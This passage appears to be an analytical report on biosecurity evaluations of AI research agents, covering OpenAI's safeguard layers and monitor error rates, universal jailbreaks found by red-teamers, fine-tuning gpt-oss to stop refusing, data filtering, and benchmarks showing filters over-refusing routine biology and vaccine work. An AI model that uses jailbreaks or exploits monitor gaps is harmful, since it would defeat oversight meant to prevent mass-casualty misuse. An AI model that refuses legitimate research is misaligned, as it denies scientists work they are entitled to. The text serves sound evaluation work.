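Signature Science again examined whether the model could help design novel threats. Its specialists found that the pre-mitigation version could summarise the published literature effectively but gave no significant uplift in designing something novel, feasible and dangerous. They rated none of the conversations Critical. In February, OpenAI had reported that none of the deep research conversations reached High or Critical. The absence of High from the July statement does not necessarily indicate a worse result, because under the new framework novel threats count only towards Critical.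 However, readers cannot tell from the statement whether any conversation would have reached High under the old definition.

### What retrieval added

Two virologists from SecureBio, with six and ten years of experience handling dangerous human viruses, gave the most concrete account of how web access helped. In about ten hours of testing, they found that the agent gave more accurate citations and web addresses than earlier models, which made it easier to find information in obscure publications. They could also "stack" tasks, asking for background, experimental design, procedures and practical advice in a single request. In SecureBio's other tests, the agent was more accurate than o3 at judging which options would be most effective for an attacker.

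Most of OpenAI's question sets would not measure the benefit of stacking, because their questions are separate and a system gains nothing by connecting them. The World-Class Biology result also suggests that retrieval helped, because the agent outperformed o3 on questions whose answers lay in papers that were hard to find or combine, but made no visible progress on difficult virology questions.

But ChatGPT agent differed from o3 in its training as well as its tools, and neither SecureBio nor the seven experts compared it with the same model offline. Their findings show what the whole system could do. The findings suggest that retrieval caused much of the improvement, but they do not measure its share.

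Defending the launch, Barak wrote that the idea that models "only provide information that could be found via search" may have been true in 2024 but was no longer true. SecureBio's strongest result does not quite support this, because the answers to its ten literature questions were in publications that a search could in principle find. The agent's advantage was in finding and assembling them. This may save a trained biologist several days. A novice may never find the right paper alone, and so could gain more from the agent's help, but only if they can use what the paper contains.

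## Safeguards for a model that reads the web

A developer cannot remove papers with hazardous details from the web, and a research agent that could not read scientific literature would be of little use. The safeguards therefore have to control what the agent does with what it reads. OpenAI built several layers of protection for ChatGPT agent and published test results for some of them. By 2026 other researchers were measuring how often such safeguards block dangerous requests and ordinary biology requests.

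### How browsing changes the problem

OpenAI filtered the training data of its reasoning models to remove sensitive material that could help people make weapons. This limits what a model can recall, but a model with a browser can find similar text on public web pages. OpenAI warned in the deep research system card that web research could produce "a level of detail that our models would not otherwise provide". An outside tester had used the agent to identify the social media and communication channels of a group known for promoting violence.

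Refusal training also becomes less reliable, because it works best when the request itself looks dangerous. A research task may look harmless until the agent opens a particular paper.

When a filter runs also matters, because an agent can work for many minutes while the user watches a summary of its reasoning and a record of its steps. If the filter checks only the finished report, the user may already have seen what it would remove. OpenAI acknowledged that disallowed biological information could briefly appear this way even when ChatGPT agent's final answer was blocked. The company thought the fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm, but reported no test of this.

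An agent's searches and intermediate steps give a monitor more evidence than a single question does. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested one agent's safeguards for 40 hours, considered it more robust to monitor the reasoning as well as the final output, because the reasoning can reveal what the model is trying to do. It also warned that this monitoring could become a single point of failure because the protections relied on it so heavily.

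### The layers of protection

The safeguards listed in OpenAI's system card for deep research include filtered training data, an input filter, training to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring for misuse. The card also mentions a blocklist, but only to protect personal information. OpenAI gave no detection rates for its biological monitoring.

The safeguards for ChatGPT agent were more extensive. OpenAI worked with outside experts to divide biological content into three groups. Weaponisation covers help that has almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covers practical help with biological agents that could serve either medicine or an attack. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all weaponisation requests and to avoid detailed, actionable help with dual-use topics.

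A fast topic classifier then checks every conversation as it happens and passes anything related to biology to a reasoning monitor, a language model that assigns the content to one of the three groups and determines whether the user may see it. The system scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the final output. OpenAI did not specify whether the scan includes the full text of the pages the agent retrieves.

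OpenAI also blocks the agent from certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity. This product-wide rule can do little to limit biological risk, because the hazardous details may be in the same journals that ordinary researchers read.

In addition to these filters, automated systems and human reviewers look for accounts that seek help with biological weapons. OpenAI can ban the users and, in extreme cases, notify the police. This monitoring is important because, in OpenAI's threat model, an attacker would need the agent for weeks or months. OpenAI tested the process on two days of traffic from its own testers. Every active tester was flagged for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The test shows that the process can catch people who persistently ask for dangerous material, but it does not measure how often users are wrongly banned, and a cautious attacker would be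 harder to spot.

OpenAI's greatest concern was a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards on many different requests. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to confidential details of the monitors, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI said it had patched all seven and had either fixed the testers' 16 cases or found the content permissible. The tests did not establish how many weaknesses remained at launch, and OpenAI accepted that there might be others. Teran asked how quickly the company could detect and stop a real attacker.

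### What the detection rates mean

OpenAI reported the following results for the agent's training and its two filters:

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Hard prompts from testers with biosafety-relevant doctorates | 87.9% safe answers (o4-mini: 77.9%) |
| Safety training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real use | 96.9% safe answers (o4-mini: 90.5%) |
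| Topic classifier | Conversations representative of real traffic | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult cases labelled by biology experts | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

The topic classifier's recall, the share of biology content it caught, was 96%. The 4% it missed would never reach the reasoning monitor. Its precision, the share of flagged content that was actually biology, was about 74%. The false flags have little effect on users, because the monitor can still let that content through.

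The reasoning monitor's errors matter more. On the difficult test set, it missed about 16% of the items it should have caught, and about 35% of the items it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms to catch more dangerous content. If both filters' rates applied to the same material and their errors were independent, together they would catch about 80% of it (0.960 × 0.838). The figure for everyday requests is probably higher, because OpenAI filled the monitor's test with borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed.

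The monitor's precision in everyday use could be far lower than 0.647, because real attackers are rare. If 100 of a million biology conversations were dangerous and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, then with a recall of 0.838 it would catch 84 dangerous conversations and interrupt about 10,000 legitimate ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. OpenAI did not publish the false alarm rate among ordinary biologists, which is the figure they would most need.

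An average detection rate is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who has found a universal jailbreak. If the monitor missed each dangerous answer independently with a probability of 0.162, an attacker who needed five answers would get all of them only about once in 9,000 attempts. But with a universal jailbreak the misses are not independent, because a method that defeats the monitor once may defeat it every time. OpenAI concentrated on such attacks for this reason.

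### The novice quiz

OpenAI also tested whether novices could get useful help from the agent with its safeguards on. A contractor recruited people with STEM backgrounds outside biology. They spent at least a day getting used to the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about a known threat. They could use search engines and other resources but no language model for one quiz, and had ChatGPT agent for the other. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

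OpenAI published the average scores and their 95% confidence intervals. If the two groups that took each quiz were independent, the margin of error for the difference between their averages is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For abrin, a plant toxin, that margin is √(4.3² + 7.9²), or 9.0 points.

| Quiz | No language model | ChatGPT agent | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
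|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points | −3.2 to +14.8 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points | −13.1 to +11.3 |

Each interval includes both zero and gains of more than ten points, so neither quiz shows whether the agent helped. The two differences average 2.5 points, with an interval of roughly −5 to +10 if all four scores are independent.

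OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's *d* of 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 22 points for abrin and 26 for anthrax, so the agent would have had to raise average scores by about 13 and 16 points, respectively, to reach 0.6. The observed effects were about 0.26 for abrin and −0.03 for anthrax.

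The company then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, so the data gave no support for an effect that large. A small study can fail to detect a large effect, but these p-values also mean that if the true effect had been exactly 0.6, a result as low as the one observed would have occurred only about 5% of the time for abrin and 1% for anthrax. The study therefore gives borderline evidence against a large effect on the abrin quiz and strong evidence against one on the anthrax quiz.

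OpenAI's study cannot rule out a moderate effect. OpenAI would have needed about five times as many participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5.8 points. Whether a gain of that size matters depends on which answers improve, since a few extra marks for background knowledge are less worrying than one correct answer to a question that would otherwise stop an attacker.

Because the safeguards were on, a small gain could mean either that the underlying model could provide little help or that the safeguards blocked that help. OpenAI presented the quiz as a test of its safeguards and used the result to argue that people could not easily extract dangerous information a little at a time. This is a reasonable use of the result, but a one-hour quiz is a weak test of a threat that OpenAI expected to unfold over weeks or months.

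### What safeguards blocked in 2026

OpenAI's figures measure a filter's performance on tests the company chose. In 2026, several groups gave the same biological requests to many companies' models. They found that safeguards varied widely and that a high refusal rate did not mean a model was good at recognising danger.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to real work with agents. Fourteen experts helped write 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biosecurity hazard. Most tasks came with data files, and an agent could recognise the hidden hazards only by analysing the data. The researchers tested 16 configurations, each pairing a language model with the software that lets it use tools, and ran every task three times.

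The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards. In most configurations, most refusals came from the provider's filter, a separate program that screens requests, rather than from the model. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined 4%.

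Wintermute and colleagues concluded that the filters were reacting mainly to words such as "pathogen". The test's design partly explains this pattern, because the routine tasks contained many such words and the hazardous tasks avoided them. The researchers also cited the strong correlation between the two refusal rates (0.91), but this could arise because some companies are more cautious than others. Even so, the results show that a filter can obstruct legitimate research while missing a hazard that takes biological analysis to recognise.

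When asked to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and the Grok models correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were simply given the task. This suggests reasoning may help, but the gain is small, and the provider filters blocked so many runs that few of the models' own decisions remained to study.

Filters work better when the hazard is explicit in the request. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set described the same task, but the target was a harmless human protein in the first, a protein from a higher-risk pathogen in the second, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen in the third. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, used the same sets and found that the provider's filter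 for a Claude Opus model blocked the highest-risk version 55 percentage points more often than the harmless one. The hazard in these requests was visible in the prompt, whereas in BioSecBench-Refusal it was hidden in the data. Filters face a similar difficulty with a browsing agent if the hazard is in a page that the agent retrieves later.

Overall refusal rates in RefusalBench ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To measure how well each model distinguished between risk levels, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's *J*, which here is the refusal rate for the highest-risk requests minus the rate for the harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Since each risk level had the same number of requests, the strictest model must have refused at least 84% of the harmless ones, so its *J* could be no higher than about 0.16. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although it ranked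 only seventh for overall refusals. However, a high *J* is not necessarily ideal, because the highest-risk requests in the main test were also framed as legitimate research.

SecureBio tested a wider range of models on direct questions, without tools. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) used 398 prompts that they thought a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that they thought it should answer. The 52 models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the risky prompts. Most answered more than 98% of the acceptable ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of risky prompts, answered only 76%. Its mistakes were concentrated in topics close to the boundary, such as general questions about virology and biosafety.

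These studies do not give a single rate of unnecessary refusals because each defines legitimate work differently. Most models in BioTIER rarely refused its acceptable questions, while some configurations in BioSecBench-Refusal blocked most routine research tasks. None of the studies compared refusals with and without web access, so they cannot show whether browsing made the safeguards weaker or stricter.

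### Stricter filters or narrower ones

The case for stricter filters is that an unnecessary refusal delays a researcher, while a dangerous request that gets through might contribute to a catastrophe. Intent is also hard to infer. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (2026) points out that a scientist and someone seeking a weapon could ask many of the same questions. If a monitor cannot tell them apart, refusing both is safer.

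Stricter filters also do not necessarily make a model less useful. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro a few weeks after their first test, it refused 73.5% of risky prompts, up from 45.5%, while the rate at which it answered acceptable prompts had changed by about two points at most. But over the same period, refusals of risky prompts fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and 12 points for Grok 4.20, so a single test result may not hold a few weeks later.

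One argument against these safeguards is that they hinder legitimate research. For an agent that works in many steps, one refusal can end the whole task. If each of ten steps had an independent 10% chance of an unnecessary refusal, 65% of legitimate projects would fail. Mahato found that the provider's filter blocked 33% of legitimate biology questions for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none for two models from other companies. A laboratory cannot recover these questions by adding its own, more precise filter, because the provider has already refused them. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a researcher's experience of the problem. It is one person's account, but refusals of vaccine work would be especially harmful because they could weaken defences against the threats the safeguards are meant to prevent.

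Critics can also question how much protection one company's strictness provides. In BioTIER, the most permissive model answered 95% of the prompts that the researchers wanted models to refuse. The benefit of a stricter filter therefore depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere, while legitimate users are restricted either way. Refusals by stronger models can still be useful, since a weaker model may give worse help and the test did not measure whether the answers were accurate or useful.

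The measurements support making filters more precise rather than uniformly stricter. If a filter blocks routine work more often than hidden hazards, making it uniformly stricter would mostly add to the burden on researchers. Marshall and colleagues propose refusing a narrow set of the most dangerous topics for nearly everyone, reserving a wider set of dual-use topics for verified scientists, and leaving the rest of biology open.

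OpenAI has moved towards this kind of system. In July 2025 it planned to give vetted customers a version of ChatGPT agent that would answer dual-use questions in detail but still block weaponisation. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI released new life-sciences models only to organisations that do legitimate research, aim to improve human health and maintain strong security. A separate tier, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's mainline models for biological work. In May the company began sponsoring access to GPT-Rosalind, its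 restricted life-sciences model, for vetted developers of biodefence tools, according to Buntz's *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (2026).

Vetting gives OpenAI information that a filter cannot get from a prompt, such as who the user is and what controls their laboratory has. But safety then depends on those controls, as OpenAI acknowledged in the ChatGPT agent card, because a careless or dishonest member of an approved organisation could misuse the less restricted model. Because these programmes admit organisations, they offer little to students or independent researchers whose legitimate questions the standard filter blocks.

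## Whether web search can replace knowledge a model lacks

Some developers filter hazardous biology out of the text they train models on, so that the models never learn it. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says the organisation supplied datasets and lists of dangerous topics for this purpose. But a model with a browser may be able to look up what the filter removed, in which case filtering does little to limit a research agent.

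The question matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numerical parameters that hold what a model has learned). Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, without the monitoring and account bans that guard against misuse of ChatGPT agent. Users can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Gaps in the model's knowledge may be among the few remaining limits.

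### Stored and retrieved knowledge

Stored knowledge is what a model can recall without browsing, and retrieved knowledge is what it reads during the task. Retrieval can help in several ways, which are easier to distinguish with a harmless example. Suppose a cook asks how long to boil an egg in La Paz.

The model can look up the city's altitude, about 3,600 metres, even if it never learned it. To work out the cooking time, it may need to combine the altitude with a table showing that water boils at about 88°C there and a page on how eggs set at different temperatures. If a search returns one website that recommends an extra minute and another that recommends double the time, the model also has to judge which is right. Someone who knows a little physics may notice that one of the sites has copied a sea-level recipe.

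Let *s* be the probability that a model can recall a fact it needs without searching, *f* the probability that a search finds the fact if the model can't recall it, and *u* the probability that the model then relies on the right page and uses it correctly. The model gets the fact right with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*fu*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that filtering cuts *s* from 0.8 to 0.3, while *f* and *u* are both 0.9. Without search, the unfiltered model's accuracy is 50 percentage points higher. With search, the unfiltered model gets 96% of such facts right and the filtered model 87%, so most of the gap disappears. But if a project needs ten such facts and the errors are independent, the unfiltered model gets all ten right 68% of the time and the filtered model 24%. If filtering also removes the background that helps a model judge sources, so that *u* falls to 0.6, the filtered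 model gets all ten right only 2% of the time.

Search could therefore restore most of a model's test score and still leave a long task much harder. The calculation exaggerates the difference for a user who checks the answers or tries again.

### What filtered models could no longer answer

The most direct evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading models. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text with most documents that touched on weapons-relevant biology removed. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of all documents, far more than were hazardous, because the researchers preferred removing harmless documents to missing hazardous ones.

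The researchers measured the result with biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice set on which deep research scored 90%. They found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so a model can do fairly well on the full set without knowing any biology. To limit such shortcuts, they used two smaller sets. One had 868 questions, excluding those that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the other, which had 1,076 questions, they calculated how likely the model found each answer separately, without showing it the options side by side.

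On the second set, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice set, they scored below the unfiltered model, but a method that suppresses knowledge after training lowered scores further. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The gaps also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text about the kind of topics they had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such retraining, whereas filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps.

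The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, expecting this to work better than leaving the subject out, but it often raised the filtered models' scores instead. Perhaps even false biology taught them to recognise plausible answers. This is another reason to be careful about treating a multiple-choice score as a measure of knowledge.

### Supplying the missing text

O'Brien and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked for questions whose answers an expert would know, that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract, and that anyone could answer easily after reading it. Each model then took the test twice, once from memory and once with the relevant abstract provided, to imitate a search tool.

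When given the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all performed well. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering cannot prevent a model from using hazardous information it receives during a task.

The study also tested filtering combined with circuit breaking, a training step that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. These models resisted answering even when the supplied abstract contained the answer. But retraining removed this protection, and no model in the study withstood retraining and supplied text together.

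This is strong evidence about looking up facts, but it covers only the last part of the process. The test sets *f* in the formula to 1, because the abstract always contains the answer. *u* is also close to 1, because no other page contradicts the abstract and the question is easy for anyone who has read it. The filtered models never had to choose a search term, combine several papers or decide which of two papers was wrong. The result is therefore close to the best that search could do for these models on single facts.

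It is uncertain how far the result applies to leading systems. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the full WMDP biology set, so even that model knew little compared with deep research systems. A larger model would probably search better, and it might work out some of the missing facts from general biology, which would make filtering less effective.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

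*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI studied a much stronger open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it. The aim was to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Developers had usually reported how often their open-weight models refused harmful requests, which shows little about what the models can do after someone retrains them. OpenAI therefore made one version of gpt-oss that no longer refused, and a second that was also trained on biology tasks with a web browser to make it as capable as possible.

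The hypothetical attacker had technical expertise and computing time worth millions of dollars, but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. Although this attacker is far from a novice, the study is still relevant to OpenAI's novice threshold because a skilled team could alter a model and publish it for others to download.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a helpful-only version of o3. They also included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial agent apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what a browser could add to an open-weight model. The table summarises the results they reported for the version of gpt-oss trained to be as capable as possible.

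| Test | What it mainly requires | Human comparison | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Recalling or working out obscure facts | Expert consensus 80% | 1 point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Long-form biorisk questions | Combining knowledge into a detailed answer | Experts about 20% | Lower | Within the noise of all three |
| ProtocolQA | Judging why a published procedure failed | 80th-percentile expert 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
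| TroubleshootingBench | Judging why an unpublished procedure failed | 12 experts with doctorates | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Four SecureBio tests, averaged | Practical laboratory knowledge and rare expertise | Virologists 22% on the original version of one test | Similar | 3–5 points above DeepSeek with browsing |

The human score on the long-form questions provides a baseline for OpenAI's earlier results for deep research and its successors, which had none. If experts score about 20%, those models' written answers were at least as good as an expert's by this rubric. The figure is approximate, and experts writing under time pressure may do worse than in their own work.

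For the new TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down procedures they had used in the laboratory and that were not available online. The scientists then introduced errors, often in physical steps that depend on hands-on experience. Because a search cannot find the correct version, the test comes closer than ProtocolQA to measuring a model's own judgement. gpt-oss scored below o3, which scored below the experts. However, the final set has only 52 procedures, so a score of 30% would have a standard error of about six points.

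The study's main finding was that even the most capable version of gpt-oss remained below o3 overall on OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold. The margin was not large, since the two models were about equal on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI had described o3 as on the cusp of High in April, and it treated ChatGPT agent as High 19 days before Wallace and colleagues published their results. A model slightly below o3 may therefore be close to the threshold, and OpenAI cannot restrict an open-weight model after its release.

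OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to the risk from open-weight models that people could already download. The evidence for this is fairly good. Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the extra training, which should have made it look more dangerous relative to the other models, but its lead was small or absent on most tests. OpenAI acknowledged, however, that small increases in risk could add up across open-weight releases, as it had argued they could across its own models.

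The researchers later reworded their conclusion. In August 2025 they wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the 2026 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, they wrote that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

### What browsing added to gpt-oss

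Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. The biology training apparently added less. They charted the scores of the different versions but gave no figure in the text for browsing alone. Removing refusals clearly accounts for much of the gain on the long-form questions, where the released model scored zero because it declined to answer.

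The researchers gave gpt-oss a browser because, they wrote, earlier work had shown that browsing "substantially improves" results on biological risk tests. That claim is stronger than OpenAI's published comparisons support, since the largest gain OpenAI had reported in biology was seven points. Browsing may have helped gpt-oss more, because it is a smaller model and probably lacks more of the relevant knowledge, but this is a guess without separate figures for the effect of browsing.

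OpenAI guarded against contamination more carefully than in its first tests of deep research. For ProtocolQA, it blocked browsing models from certain sites, including a public repository of laboratory procedures. For the cybersecurity tests, it blocked every site it could find that contained solutions, and it saw no cheating. With those sites blocked, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cybersecurity runs, and browsing found something useful in only 4%. This supports OpenAI's earlier conclusion that browsing had raised deep research's hacking scores mainly through leaked solutions.

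The study also contains indirect evidence about filtering. OpenAI had removed hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several collections of biology text. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had been trained on the full collections. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing requests, they performed about equally well in biology.

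This is consistent with the large effect that O'Brien and colleagues found for their filter, because halving a collection removes very few facts completely. If a fact appears in five documents and each has an even chance of removal, the chance that all five disappear is 1 in 32. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove every such document. The comparison with o4-mini is therefore little evidence about the effect of thorough filtering. Wallace and colleagues noted that restoring the removed documents might still make gpt-oss more capable, but they did not test this.

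Neither study directly answers whether search can replace missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed the knowledge but supplied the right text themselves instead of having the model search for it. Wallace and colleagues used a real browser but had no version of gpt-oss trained without the filter. A direct test would compare a filtered and an unfiltered model, each with and without search. If their scores differed widely without search but were the same with it, search would have replaced the knowledge the filter removed. The test would also need some questions that depend on several papers and some on which sources conflict, because questions about isolated facts would miss the parts of research where stored knowledge may matter most.

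### METR's review

Outside experts examined OpenAI's method before the release, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR reviewed whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to find the worst case, but did not judge the model's overall risk or whether OpenAI should release it. It published an account of its review in October 2025.

METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17. METR counted eight, probably because it left out an urgent recommendation that it considered only partly addressed.

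Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. METR pointed out that o3 had exceeded the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time, all except ProtocolQA. If OpenAI was relying on that test to place o3 below High, any error in it could change the rating of other models. METR asked for additional checks, and OpenAI corrected problems that had inflated models' scores and reran all the models. OpenAI also tried harder to improve gpt-oss at this kind of task, but the model still fell short of the experts. This makes the result more convincing than a low score from a model that hadn't been trained for such tasks.

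The partly addressed recommendation was to provide clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it made a "holistic" decision using test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them, explain why it chose them or say how it had registered them. OpenAI therefore had specific scores in mind, which its earlier documents had not made clear, but outsiders still could not tell how far gpt-oss was from them.

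The review had other limits. OpenAI restricted it to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to send its account to OpenAI for approval. METR reported that OpenAI had asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, but that METR's conclusions had not changed. The imagined attacker also did not cover some realistic cases, such as METR's example of a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

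### Open-weight models in 2026

By 2026, o3 was no longer a useful upper limit for open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by the non-profit SaferAI. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, closed models much newer than o3, on biology and cybersecurity tasks. It also said GLM-5.2 refused none of the evaluation's dual-use biology tasks. The article does not say whether any of the models could search the web.

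Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, reported a similar conclusion in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Her team studied several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of leading models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. She added that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, and that nobody has a good way to test the whole path.

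Guerra's account does not name the models or the tests, or mention web access. It supports the claim that an open-weight model can match closed ones, but it does not show whether the models knew the relevant biology or looked it up. This matters for a filtered model because the filter is of little use if the model can look up what was removed.

Most open-weight developers provide even less evidence. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to evaluate such models that account for their particular risks. It also reviews 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria, and most met none. Despite its gaps, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was therefore unusually thorough for an evaluation of an open-weight model.

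The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examined filtering in specialised models that work with proteins. Filtering reduced the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but further training could sometimes restore the lost abilities. These models learn mainly from biological data, so the study concerns stored knowledge, not web search. It suggests that the durability O'Brien and colleagues found in small language models may not extend to every kind of model.

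### Whether filtering is still worthwhile

The most serious objection to filtering is that it removes facts but leaves a model's general ability to read, and a research agent is useful mainly because it can find, understand and combine facts. In the experiment with supplied abstracts, the ability to read was enough to make up for the missing biology. Filtering may therefore do little to hinder an attacker who can connect an open-weight model to a search engine, and it deprives legitimate scientists working offline of a source of ordinary knowledge.

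O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote that if hazardous information is easy to find, a model that retrieves it adds little uplift, because a person could use the search tool directly. This holds for a single fact on an obvious page but is less convincing for harder research, which, as RAND's 2023 exercise suggested, depends on reading and interpretation as well as access.

But the same point can be made in favour of filtering. Interpretation depends on background knowledge, and a model that has never learned a subject may search for the wrong thing or trust a bad source, as a novice would. No study described here has tested whether filtered models make such mistakes. If they do, even a few extra errors could ruin a long project, as the calculation with ten facts shows. Filtering also takes little computing power; in *Deep Ignorance*, it used less than 1% of what training required.

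On this evidence, filtering is a reasonable precaution, but it does not prove that a browsing agent is safe. A filtered model that fails a biology test from memory may pass once it can read the relevant papers, so the developer needs to test it with search as well. RAND's August strategy (2026) takes a similar view of safeguards in general. It lists protections for open-source models as one of nine measures, which also include screening customers who buy biological materials and monitoring how people use AI models.

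Filtering may be more useful for closed models. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a company could leave dual-use knowledge out of a model and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions could search. The model could then answer a trusted vaccine researcher's questions fully but would have little information to give other users. This would work only if the company also controlled what the model could find on the open web, which it can't do with an open-weight model because the user decides what that model can search.

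## Biological risk assessments after web search became standard

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), ChatGPT had web browsing on by default, but many programs that reached the same models through OpenAI's developer interface (the API) did not use it. Companies have less reason to test what browsing adds when it is built into a general model than when they launch it as a separate product, and later assessments tend to treat the model and its tools as one system. Developers also describe their results with labels that look interchangeable but refer to different measurements.

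### Four labels with different meanings

Anterola and colleagues compared the current wording of three developers' biology thresholds. The table adds ASL-3, the label Anthropic used in 2025.

| Label | Developer | What the label names | Whom the model would help | Help required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 | Anthropic | A set of protections | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help in making or obtaining CBRN weapons |
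| CB-1 | Anthropic | A capability | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help in making or obtaining, and deploying, known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| High | OpenAI | A capability | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat |
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Google DeepMind | An outcome | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" in set scenarios |

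ASL-3 refers to a set of protections, so Anthropic can apply it without having found the capability they guard against. CB-1 refers to a capability, which includes deploying a weapon as well as making one. OpenAI's definition of High covers only creating a threat, so a model that helped novices with production but not with release could be High without reaching CB-1. OpenAI's definition also includes a comparison with the tools of 2021, which the CB-1 wording does not.

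Google's level depends on expected harm, which depends partly on how many people attempt an attack. In a hypothetical example, ten people a year attempt an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and one success would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 100 deaths a year, so a model that doubles each attacker's chance of success adds another 100. With only one attacker a year, the same model would add 10. The two cases would count the same under OpenAI's definition, because each attacker gets the same help, but they might count differently under Google's.

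Anterola and colleagues make a similar point about the companies' cybersecurity thresholds. They think the three lower biology thresholds largely converge, because all three concern known weapons and people with limited expertise, but they call this convergence "only textual". Even if the thresholds agree on the kind of person at issue, testers still need to know how much help is too much.

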